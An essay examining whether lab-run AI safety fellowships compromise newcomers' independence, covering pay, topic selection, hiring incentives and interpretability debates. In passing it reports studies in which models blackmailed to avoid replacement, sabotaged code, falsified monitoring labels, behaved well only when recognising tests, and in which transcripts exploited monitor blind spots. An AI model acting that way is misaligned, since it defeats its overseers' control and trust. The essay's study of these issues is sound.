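# Lab-run fellowships and the independence of new AI safety researchers

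## What are lab-run safety fellowships, and what would independence mean?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it, engineers build it badly, or a system pursues aims its makers never intended. People usually enter the field through courses, fellowships and first jobs, together called the talent pipeline. Some of these fellowships are run by labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A lab-run fellowship is a fixed-term, paid research placement funded by a lab and mentored by its staff. The question of independence arises because newcomers on these placements learn to look for faults in AI models from a company that sells AI models.

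### The programmes in late 2026

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot in December 2024. Anthropic offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time research under its staff, on subjects such as adversarial robustness (whether a model still behaves as intended when someone tries to trick it) and scalable oversight (how to supervise a system whose work people can no longer easily check). The fellows would not be Anthropic employees. Anthropic aimed for each fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author.

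The pilot grew quickly, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, in four-month cohorts. Anthropic's terms for the May and July 2026 cohorts give each fellow $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute, the processor time used to train and run models. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months. The compute budget for the same period is about $60,000, nearly as much as the stipend.

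One fellow developed a quick way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its own models. In a project on "subliminal learning", a "teacher" model that favoured owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, provided that both had started from the same base model. Another group of fellows put 16 frontier models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive files. They found that models from several labs resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. This finding is only weak evidence of the fellows' independence, since a result that embarrasses every lab does little to put the sponsor at a disadvantage against its competitors.

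Early in 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of past fellows had produced papers. It later said that over 65% had published work. The two measures differ, and the later one presumably includes people who had only just finished, so the drop may not mean much.

The programme has also expanded beyond its original subject. A careers notice from an engineering school, USC Viterbi (2026), lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes), and economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. At least two of these sound as relevant to building models as to making them safe. A separate posting, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers philosophers, lawyers, economists and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months' work from 12 January 2027, building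 tests and training environments in their own disciplines for Claude, Anthropic's model. The pay is well above the ordinary fellow's, and the work is at least partly about making Claude more capable.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened a Residency for people much further on in their careers: professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies, and senior engineers. Applications closed on 22 November. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and Anthropic pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so even the shortest placement pays about $40,000. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) lists the London rate as £265,000 to £375,000. Residents need no background in machine learning. They get a mentor, a compute budget and time for self-study, and they work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

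OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. It is also a pilot, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI gives fellows a monthly stipend, mentors from its staff, support with compute, and credits for its API, through which outside customers pay to use its models, but no access to its internal systems. Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation, a Berkeley non-profit that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, supports AI safety research. By the end, each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). OpenAI's priority areas include safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents, privacy-preserving methods and the most severe kinds of misuse.

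Google DeepMind appears to have no safety fellowship. Its safety staff mentor newcomers through an outside programme, MATS, which lists Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team among its mentors in London. DeepMind's Research Ready scheme offers paid summer placements to students from backgrounds under-represented in AI. At the University of Cambridge, the placements ran from 6 July to 28 August 2026, and students worked with university researchers on AI in general rather than on safety.

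MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the obvious comparison because no lab runs it. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes it as the largest and best-known research programme in technical AI safety. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, more than 630 researchers have been through it and have co-authored over 220 papers. The main fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. For the autumn 2026 round, Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) lists a $12,500 stipend, $20,000 for compute, and free housing and meals. The weekly stipend is about a third of what Anthropic pays, though free housing and meals in Berkeley make up some of the difference. Although no lab runs MATS, its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as from research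 groups outside the labs, such as Redwood Research.

MATS now also has a residency, which offers experienced researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious research agenda, meaning the set of questions and methods a person or group has chosen to pursue. According to cleverhack, residents set their own agenda, earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and have no preset cap on compute. A senior physicist choosing between the two residencies would be paid at a much higher rate at Anthropic, but for half a year at most and to work on a problem from the lab's list.

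### Why the labs say they run them

When Anthropic launched the pilot, it argued that the problems ahead need more researchers than the field has, and that many able engineers and scientists want to move into safety but don't know how. It had some evidence that mentoring works, because in the previous year its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which appeared at leading conferences. It also wanted a greater diversity of perspectives. Anthropic gave a more direct motive in the same announcement, writing that supporting newcomers speeds up progress towards "our AI safety priorities", meaning Anthropic's own.

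Anthropic gives a different reason for the Residency. It argues that as models get better at carrying out research, the scarce human skill becomes framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other sciences often have this skill already. That reason fits poorly with giving them problems that somebody else has outlined. The best reply is probably that newcomers have to learn the field before setting an agenda in it, and the Residency lasts only six weeks.

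OpenAI says its fellowship is meant to support independent research and develop the next generation of talent. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes it as part of a wider trend of large AI developers paying for outside research through fellowships, residencies and university partnerships. Fellowships also help labs recruit. Rumage discusses Anthropic's programme in the context of fierce competition for AI talent, and Anthropic has told applicants that a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". More than a third of its past fellows have gone on to work there. A company can sincerely want there to be more safety researchers and also want the first chance to hire them.

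OpenAI's announcement got a colder reception, largely because of its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that it came only hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When one of the teams, Superalignment, started in 2023, OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker reporting. OpenAI closed it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike is now at Anthropic and is a mentor in its fellowship. OpenAI closed the second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024 and a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

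The coincidence of dates proves less than it seems to, because nobody arranges a five-month programme with a host and an application form in a few hours. OpenAI knew the article was coming, since the reporters had asked to interview its researchers, and it could have timed the announcement accordingly, but that would be evidence about how it handles the press more than about the fellowship. The more serious complaint in The Next Web is that the fellowship sends outsiders to work on safety at arm's length from the company instead of rebuilding the teams inside it. On this view, the fellows are too removed from OpenAI to make its models safer. They could also be too dependent on it to judge it freely, which is the worry about independence, since a fellow with no influence over the company might still need its good opinion.

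### Five parts of independence

Calling a researcher "independent" is vague, so it helps to ask five questions: who pays them, who picks the research question, who controls access to the models and computers, who approves publication, and who offers the next job.

Imagine a physicist, Ilse, who has just finished her doctorate and joins a lab's fellowship for four months. The lab pays her stipend and computing bills, so she depends on it entirely for money. Her mentor suggests three projects, and she picks one and adapts it to her own interests, so she is partly free in what she studies. She runs her experiments on external infrastructure, meaning public interfaces that anyone can pay for and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This makes her fairly independent of the lab for access. She would be less independent if she needed internal access, meaning the use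 of unreleased models, training runs, tools or data, because the lab could withdraw it at any time. If her agreement also provides for company review, in which the lab checks a paper or post before it can be released, she depends on the lab to publish. But she has a university post starting in the autumn, so she will need nothing from the lab after she leaves.

If Ilse moved to a programme like MATS and kept the same mentor, one of the five answers would change, because somebody else would pay her. Her choice of question may be no wider than before if the mentor brings the same three projects, and the lab may still want to see the paper before publication if the mentor is to be a co-author.

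A fellow's independence also can't be measured by simply adding up these five freedoms. If a finding is awkward for the lab, a fellow who cannot publish without permission but is free in the other four respects may be worse off than one who has a little less freedom in all five.

### Selection and socialisation

If former fellows turn out to think better of the labs than other safety researchers do, the cause could be a selection effect or a socialisation effect. A selection effect is a difference that comes from who applied, who was admitted or who stayed. In this case, people who already liked the labs would have been the ones who wanted to spend four months with them. A socialisation effect is a difference that arises because the experience changed the group's members. A sceptic might arrive, make friends, learn to see the problems as the mentors do, and go home less sceptical.

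According to an estimate that cleverhack cites, the Anthropic programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3% to 10% for other selective full-time programmes. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, selectors could fill every place several times over with able candidates of almost any outlook. They could favour one outlook without intending to, because assessing "fit" and "promise" takes a good deal of judgement.

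Surveying fellows before and after the programme would help separate the two effects, as would comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A survey of former fellows alone cannot do this. Separating the effects matters because they need different remedies. Changing how mentors treat fellows will not affect selection, and a broader intake will not help much if four months is enough to bring everyone round to the lab's views. Either effect could lead to sponsorship bias, the tendency of funded research to favour the funder.

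### The worry and the defence in outline

Critics of lab-run fellowships rarely set their case out in steps. Put as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Lab-run fellowships train enough of the field's newcomers to affect the field as a whole.
2. The labs decide, or heavily steer, which questions those newcomers study.
3. The prospect of a lab job affects who enters the field and what they are willing to say.
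4. The labs can delay, soften or stop findings before publication.
5. In other fields, industry funding has tilted research towards the funder, and AI safety has no special protection against this.
6. Therefore the labs have more influence over which questions get studied, which views get on and what gets published than is healthy in a field whose work includes judging the labs.

The programme figures bear on premise 1. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows in under two years, while MATS has trained about 630 researchers since it began. One lab's programme therefore accounts for a large share of new safety researchers, though well short of all of them. Premise 5 is an argument from analogy, and the case could hold without it if the evidence for premises 2 to 4 were good enough.

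The defence is shorter:

1. Relevant safety work needs frontier models, a great deal of compute, and guidance from people who build such models.
2. Newcomers cannot get enough of these without depending on a lab.
3. The field gains more in researchers and results than it loses in independence.
4. Therefore newcomers do well to take the places, and the field does well to welcome them.

The two conclusions are compatible, since safety research might need the labs' help and also lose some of its independence by taking it. The defence is weakest at premise 2. If another body could offer newcomers the same models, money and mentors with fewer conditions, the benefits would no longer be a reason to accept the dependence.

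## Do the labs decide which questions newcomers study?

Anthropic decides which questions its fellows can choose from. Its mentors "pitch" project ideas that fit the lab's research priorities, and Anthropic tells applicants that fellows choose a project and shape it in close collaboration with the mentor. The aim is a public result, usually a paper. The 2024 pilot worked in much the same way, with Anthropic matching fellows to mentors in areas it had named beforehand.

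### Where a fellow has a choice

For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic named 15 possible mentors and five research areas. Two of the areas, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness, had also been in the pilot. The others were "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to fund AI welfare research, since a finding that Claude can suffer would be very inconvenient for it. The list presumably reflects what Anthropic's researchers think important as well as what the company needs.

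Fellows have a fair amount of freedom within these areas. With 15 or more mentors, there are probably many pitches to choose from, and fellows then have a say in which models to test, what to measure, and whether to follow up a surprising result. That last decision can matter more than the original pitch, because experiments often lead in directions nobody planned.

A fellow has much less say over the kind of research. The project must be empirical and fit into four months, and it will mostly use external infrastructure. These conditions rule out some subjects even if no one at Anthropic disapproves of them. A year-long study of how a chatbot affects lonely people would take too long, and it would need usage records that only the company holds. The empirical requirement also excludes a mathematician who wants to prove theorems about rational agents.

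Anthropic also sends applicants to a list of open problems that its alignment staff wrote. It introduces the list by asking what research AI developers will find useful for making their future systems safe. That is a sensible way to avoid wasted work, but it treats the developer as the audience. Research for other audiences would tend to do badly by this standard, such as work that would help a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release or help a court decide who should pay for an injury.

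OpenAI's priority areas, such as safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, are so broad that most technical projects could fit, so its fellows' freedom will depend mainly on their mentors. Anthropic's Residency is narrower on paper because its problems are outlined in advance, though a professor may well negotiate over them.

Newcomers elsewhere also choose among other people's questions. SPAR, a mentoring program that no lab runs, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and many of the listings described what the newcomer would do. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, comes closer to offering a free choice. Its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes fellows as carrying out a project "of their choice". Nine months later, its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes the project as carried out "under expert guidance". Both descriptions are probably accurate,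 and both would fit most fellowships, including Anthropic's, because beginners need guidance to know which questions are hopeless or already answered.

The programmes differ mostly in who proposes the projects. The first project on SPAR's list comes from two computer scientists at Berkeley and the next from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. A newcomer at SPAR can reject one mentor's view of what matters and find another mentor who disagrees with it. An Anthropic fellow can do this only to the extent that Anthropic's own staff disagree with each other.

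### Lab fellows' topics and other newcomers' topics

Anthropic's fellows have published on a range of technical subjects, but nearly all their work is about the model itself, including how it behaves, how someone could misuse it and what goes on inside it. One group built AI agents that found flaws in blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that hold and move money automatically. A thief could use these flaws to steal $4.6 million. The agents also found two previously unknown, or "zero-day", vulnerabilities. Another group released an open-source method for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams that partly trace the steps a model takes to reach an output. A third project, SLEIGHT-Bench, is a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors.

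Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London that no lab runs, offers technical topics that look much like those in Anthropic's programme. Its announcement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, lists mentors on scheming (a model's hidden pursuit of its own aims), mechanistic interpretability, and AI control (keeping a system harmless even if it is working against its owners). The main difference is that Pivotal also offers projects on legal tests of AI safety, strategies for middle-sized countries, and the geopolitics of superintelligence.

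That difference may arise simply because Anthropic recruits programmers for a technical programme. It may also be shrinking now that the programme has an economics and policy track. However, fellows on that track will study the economics and politics of AI at an institute that belongs to an AI company.

A more systematic comparison would need a count of projects. Garg set out to make one for MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026. While applying for places in AI safety, mostly without success, Garg had read many project descriptions. For the count, Garg collected projects and mentors' streams from the programmes' public lists and labelled each with its research themes. Garg regards each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter, and therefore thinks the lists together show where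 the field is betting on its newcomers.

Lists like these record what mentors offered, which may differ from what newcomers wanted to do or managed to finish, and the labels depend on one person's judgement. A bigger problem for measuring lab influence is that MATS draws some of its mentors from the labs, and Pivotal has had one from DeepMind. If a theme were equally common in these programmes and at Anthropic, that might be because Anthropic had picked the questions any sensible person would pick, or because lab staff were proposing projects in both places.

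Newcomers can get a lab's question even from a mentor who doesn't work at a lab. The Berkeley project at the top of SPAR's list aims to build a "neural circuit breaker" that detects internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and stops it before it acts. Its account of those behaviours comes from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, in which fellows put 16 models into simulated companies. Scientists usually build on other groups' results, and it would be silly to treat that as control. Still, a lab that trains newcomers to produce well-known papers will influence what other newcomers study later.

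### What companies and universities publish

There is better evidence about the companies' research as a whole, which newcomers read and may later join. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities produced from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for safety-related words and had a language model check the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A language model sorted these into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers credited each institution by its share of the authors.

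Company work clustered in two of the eight categories, alignment and testing, and most of it dealt with models before release. Ethics and bias was much more prominent in the universities' work. The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers for signs of interest in risky uses and effects of AI after release, such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found them in only 4% of company papers.

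The university figure was 6%, compared with 4% for the companies, so professors with no products to protect were neglecting these subjects nearly as much. Commercial interest may explain some of the gap, but it can't directly explain why both figures are so low.

The universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio varied by subject. They published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medicine to the companies' 9. On hallucinations and coding errors, which paying customers notice, the count was 28 to 24. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about these faults roughly twice as often as the universities did. It is plausible that companies study the harms that lose them business and leave others to study more of the harms to third parties, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

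The study found 16 university papers and 6 company papers on persuasion, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and related behaviour. None dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Universities neglect this area partly because the companies hold the data. Outsiders who want to know what happens when millions of people use a model have to work from press reports or the few public collections of conversations. A lab can therefore affect what outsiders study by keeping its records private, even if it never pitches them a project.

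Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic events in which the model itself is the source of danger. They trace this partly to writers outside the companies, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If they are right, the field influenced the labs, and this explains some of what looks like the labs' influence on the field. Yudkowsky wrote about the dangers of AI long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and many people went to work at the labs because they already shared his worry.

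The study ends in March 2025, when Anthropic's first fellows were just starting, so it describes the companies and not their fellowships. The keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. None of the eight categories is for research on halting or slowing AI development, so the study doesn't show whether companies avoid that subject more than universities do.

Citation counts give some idea of how much attention company research gets. Allowing for shared authorship, Anthropic had 62 papers in the sample and New York University had 411, yet Anthropic's had more citations, by 8,127 to 7,136. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations measure attention more than merit, but attention matters here because a student looking for a topic will probably begin with widely cited papers.

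### Mechanistic interpretability as a test case

Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case of a critic accusing a lab of spreading its research preferences through the field. A language model is a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody writes down what each number is for. Researchers in this area try to work out what computations the model performs with those numbers.

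Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks the field has invested far too much in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the approach depends on a mistaken assumption. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hendrycks attributed the surge of interest to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

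The claim about overinvestment has support from people who did the investing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks up a model's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that people can then say what each feature stands for. In March 2025 the team gave this work a lower priority. (The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article has DeepMind lowering the priority of mechanistic interpretability in general. The version on the main site of AI Frontiers mentions only sparse autoencoders, which is closer to the team's own account.)

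At the end of 2025, the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up on completely reverse-engineering a model and said it would now judge its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal. Its main regret about sparse autoencoders was that it had measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, without knowing what any given level of accuracy was good for. When the team finally tried them on tasks with a clear right answer, the results were often poor. For example, it had predicted that detectors built with sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders were still good at turning up things nobody had thought to look for, but not good enough, in the team's view, "to justify the field's levels of investment".

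This was only a partial retreat. The team still thinks looking inside models is valuable and agrees that some researchers should continue with the ambitious version, though its members disagree about how many. So Hendrycks's first claim looks broadly right about sparse autoencoders but less clearly right about interpretability in general.

His claim about the cause is harder to test. Anthropic's leaders did promote the subject. In April 2025 Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay that called for much more work on it and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic also employs Chris Olah, whom Amodei credits with one of the first systematic attempts to understand the inner workings of AI models. In a comment below the DeepMind team's announcement, a commenter, apparently Hendrycks, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and described him as a close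 friend of the field's inner circle.

But there are other explanations, and more than one may be true. Olah was doing this work before Anthropic existed, so the company's founders may have shared a taste that was already spreading. Students wanted to do it, too. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why university researchers took it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Transformer itself gives more weight to insularity, since safety researchers in the Bay Area and London work, live and socialise together, and a few ideas can easily come to dominate such a group. The subject is also attractive in itself. The DeepMind team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, have a strong bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, so they would have needed little encouragement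 from Anthropic.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", although he thought that its successes were multiplying. Potts is an academic at Stanford, which suggests that someone can value interpretability without relying on a lab's judgment. However, he was writing for a meeting that Anthropic had organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company, which weakens the example.

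Anthropic's work also influenced the change of course by Nanda's interpretability team at DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains the change using Anthropic's pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. A team under Jack Lindsey found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

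So one Anthropic team's results helped persuade a rival lab to move away from an approach that Anthropic's leaders had championed. This is easier to reconcile with the ordinary influence of good results than with the idea that newcomers follow the chief executive's enthusiasms. But it also suggests that the field looks to the labs for its results. The DeepMind team names several people, some of them academics, who had made many of its points earlier, and the field might have saved much effort by listening to them sooner.

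A better test would compare what newcomers chose to study before and after Anthropic's leaders spoke up, and before and after the main technical results came out. Repeating a count like Garg's each year could be a start. Until then, Anthropic's influence is a reasonable partial explanation for the boom, but there is no good estimate of how much it contributed.

### When fellows find fault with the sponsor's models

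The agentic misalignment study is good evidence that the fellowship programme does not keep newcomers away from awkward questions. It found blackmail in models from several labs, so the result did Anthropic little harm relative to its competitors, but Anthropic's mentors could still have spent those months on something safer for the company.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* returned to the subject in July 2026 with four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. The fellows who studied subliminal learning found that a "teacher" model can pass on misaligned behaviour, as well as a liking for owls, even after rigorous filtering of the data. Any company that trains new models on the output of old ones has reason to worry about that. SLEIGHT-Bench covers failures of the monitors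 that labs use to watch their own systems.

A cynic would reply that a paper about blackmailing models is good publicity for a company whose leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Transformer accuses AI companies of this behavior, which it calls "safety-washing".

There is probably some truth in this, but it fails as a general argument, because no result could count in a lab's favour if finding faults is treated as safety-washing and not finding them as a cover-up. A more useful test is whether a finding would hurt a lab that presents itself this way. Findings about the company's conduct would, for instance that it released a model too early or that a safeguard it had advertised did not work for real users. None of the projects that Anthropic highlights for applicants is about the company's conduct.

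That isn't evidence of suppression, because judging a release decision requires internal records that fellows may never see, and it is a strange job for someone four months into a new field. Still, the examples show that fellows can criticise the models, but not whether they can criticise the company.

### Why an agenda can serve a lab and still be right

A question can be worth studying even if a lab benefits from the answer. The fellow who found a quick way to block new jailbreaks gave Anthropic something it needed for its own safeguards. The work was also useful to everyone else, since a jailbroken model can help people do serious harm. A company that wants customers to trust its models and a public that doesn't want to get hurt will agree on many questions to study.

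Researchers outside the labs often arrive at the same list on their own. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has written that he spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement". He focuses on these because the labs build the models, so a safety measure that no lab will adopt may protect nobody. In the discussion below the DeepMind team's announcement, one commenter took Shlegeris's remark as a sign that much of the field had given up on solving the problem and was settling for small improvements. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. This disagreement about what newcomers should study doesn't divide neatly between lab employees and everyone else.

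The main loss to the field from a lab's agenda is the work that newcomers would otherwise have done. Suppose that Ilse, the physicist who has joined a lab's fellowship, arrives wanting to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier. Her mentor pitches three projects, on monitors, model organisms and interpretability. All three are worthwhile, and she chooses monitors and writes a good paper. Her question about loneliness remains unstudied, even though nobody pressured her to drop it.

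One such case hardly matters, but with more than 200 fellows, the field could learn a great deal about monitors and very little about loneliness, even if every project was good. Readers could detect this imbalance only by counting what the whole group studied and comparing it with what newcomers elsewhere were studying. Whether it was a distortion would depend on how much the neglected questions matter, and the people pitching the projects have their own view of that.

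## Does the prospect of a lab job affect who enters and what they say?

Anthropic's fellows have a good chance of a job at the end. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. When recruiting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave a range of 25% to 50% instead.

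### How strong the incentive is

The 40% includes fellows who turned down an offer, while the 35% covers only those who joined Anthropic. The ratio between them, about seven in eight, is not a reliable acceptance rate, because the figures date from different times and the programme grew a great deal in between. The 35% would also presumably include any fellows who left without an offer and joined a year later through an ordinary application.

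The range is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the size of each cohort. If half of a cohort of 12 and a quarter of a cohort of 60 got offers, the overall rate would be 29%, nearer the bottom of the range than the middle. Anthropic also doesn't say how many fellows wanted a job. If a quarter of them had always planned to return to a doctorate or an old employer, and got no offer, a 40% offer rate across all fellows would be a 53% rate among those who wanted one.

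Some of these people would have got a job at Anthropic without the fellowship, since anyone admitted to a programme that accepts 1.6% of applicants is likely to be a strong candidate. That affects how much credit the programme deserves for their careers, but it hardly weakens the incentive. A fellow a month into the programme knows that perhaps two in five fellows will get an offer, and that the mentor's opinion will probably help decide who gets one.

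A lab job can also pay much more than a fellowship. A fellow's stipend works out at about $200,000 a year, while in late 2025 a commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's pay put its offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, lists other attractions, such as prestige, able colleagues and skills that later employers value. According to the post, many more people want to join these teams than the labs can hire. A reader replied that the main reason to work at a lab is simply that it offers more money and status than working elsewhere.

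### Where other fellows go

Most newcomers never go through Anthropic's programme, so its hiring rate could overstate how many of them end up working at a lab. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* offers a partial check, based on the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships that no lab runs, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them for non-profits.

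The author left open which fellowships send people to which labs. When a reader asked how many alumni worked for frontier labs, the author gave a rough estimate of 4.5%, or around 30 people. That estimate excluded anyone on a lab's safety team, the group most relevant here.

The published figures imply that labs employ between 4.5% and 45% of the 647 people in the group. If 80% of them work in AI safety and more than half of those are at non-profits, then fewer than 260 do safety work elsewhere, including at governments, universities and labs. Adding the 30 people who do other work at labs gives at most 290. The true share must be well below the top of the range, because some of the 260 surely work for governments and universities, but the figures don't allow a much more precise estimate.

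Even these numbers are uncertain. The author found people through LinkedIn and estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. The sample included 218 MATS profiles when the programme claimed 446 alumni, and one reader suspected that the missing half were more likely to have left the field. The author also decided quickly, and partly by eye, who counted as working in AI safety. MATS reports the same figure of about 80% for its own alumni, which is mildly reassuring, though it has an incentive to count generously.

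A fellowship that no lab runs can still lead to a job building models. In MATS's 2024 survey of its alumni, three said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Three is a small number, but alumni who do this work may be less inclined to answer a safety programme's survey.

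The profiles also show that about 11% of the alumni did another fellowship afterwards, as did about 20% of those from ERA, one of the nine programmes. Someone who goes through two programmes before finding a permanent job may spend a year needing the good opinion of mentors, many of whom work for labs.

### Four points at which views could narrow

The prospect of lab jobs could narrow the range of opinion without changing anyone's mind. It could affect who applies, whom a lab admits, what those people say before it decides whom to hire, and whom it then hires.

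People who think the labs should stop what they are doing are presumably less likely to apply to one. Career advisers also have some influence on who applies. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours tells people who want to reduce catastrophic risks that such a job is "an important option to consider", although its impact is hard to assess. It also advertises lab vacancies on its job board. Ellen, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained in the discussion of that post that readers click straight through from the board to the labs' pages without seeing any of the warnings. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

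Anthropic's published admission criteria have changed. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were excited about doing empirical safety research full-time, "including after the Fellowship", but didn't ask that they want to work at Anthropic. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". In July, the general criteria for all five tracks still included that phrase, but Anthropic had dropped the word "safety" and now wanted fellows "excited to transition into empirical AI research". Motivation to reduce catastrophic risks had become an extra point in favour of applicants to the safety track.

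A company that spends about $125,000 on each fellow's stipend and compute can reasonably prefer people it might hire. Applicants can also be interested in a job at Anthropic without agreeing with the company, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. However, someone who would refuse on principle to work for a frontier lab must either admit to not meeting the criterion about interest in a job or be evasive about it.

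Anthropic sets stricter criteria for the philosophers, lawyers and economists who will test Claude's reasoning. They must at least use Claude in their day-to-day work and be excited about AI's potential to reason well about hard questions in their field. This excludes philosophers who think that AI cannot or should not do this, though they might be good at devising tests that Claude would fail. OpenAI instead describes the work it wants, which should be "empirically grounded, technically strong, and relevant to the broader research community".

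Independent programmes may also select for what employers want. A critic of MATS claimed in late 2025 that half of its recent fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. One of its organisers rejected that figure but agreed that its mentors increasingly prioritise the ability to carry out research over knowledge of AI safety strategy. Someone who had attended two cohorts thought the critic was partly right, but said most of the fellows they had met were very concerned about the risk. These accounts all come from people with something at stake, but the shift they describe would suit the labs, which hire people who can carry out research.

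A lab has four months to learn what a fellow thinks before deciding whether to hire them, so it can learn much more than it would from an ordinary interview. Managers could use that knowledge to avoid hiring critics, but they could equally discover that a critic is good to work with. Fellows with doubts about the company may also decide they don't want an offer.

How the hope of a job affects what people say is the hardest part to observe, because unpublished criticism leaves no record. To take invented numbers, suppose a fellow has a 40% chance of a job that pays $350,000 a year more than the alternative, and believes that a blog post criticising the company would cut that chance to 35%. The post would then cost the fellow $17,500 in expected pay in the first year alone, which is more than most blog posts are worth to their writers. The fellow may be wrong, since the lab may be happy to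 hire its critics, but the belief will keep the fellow quiet until somebody corrects it.

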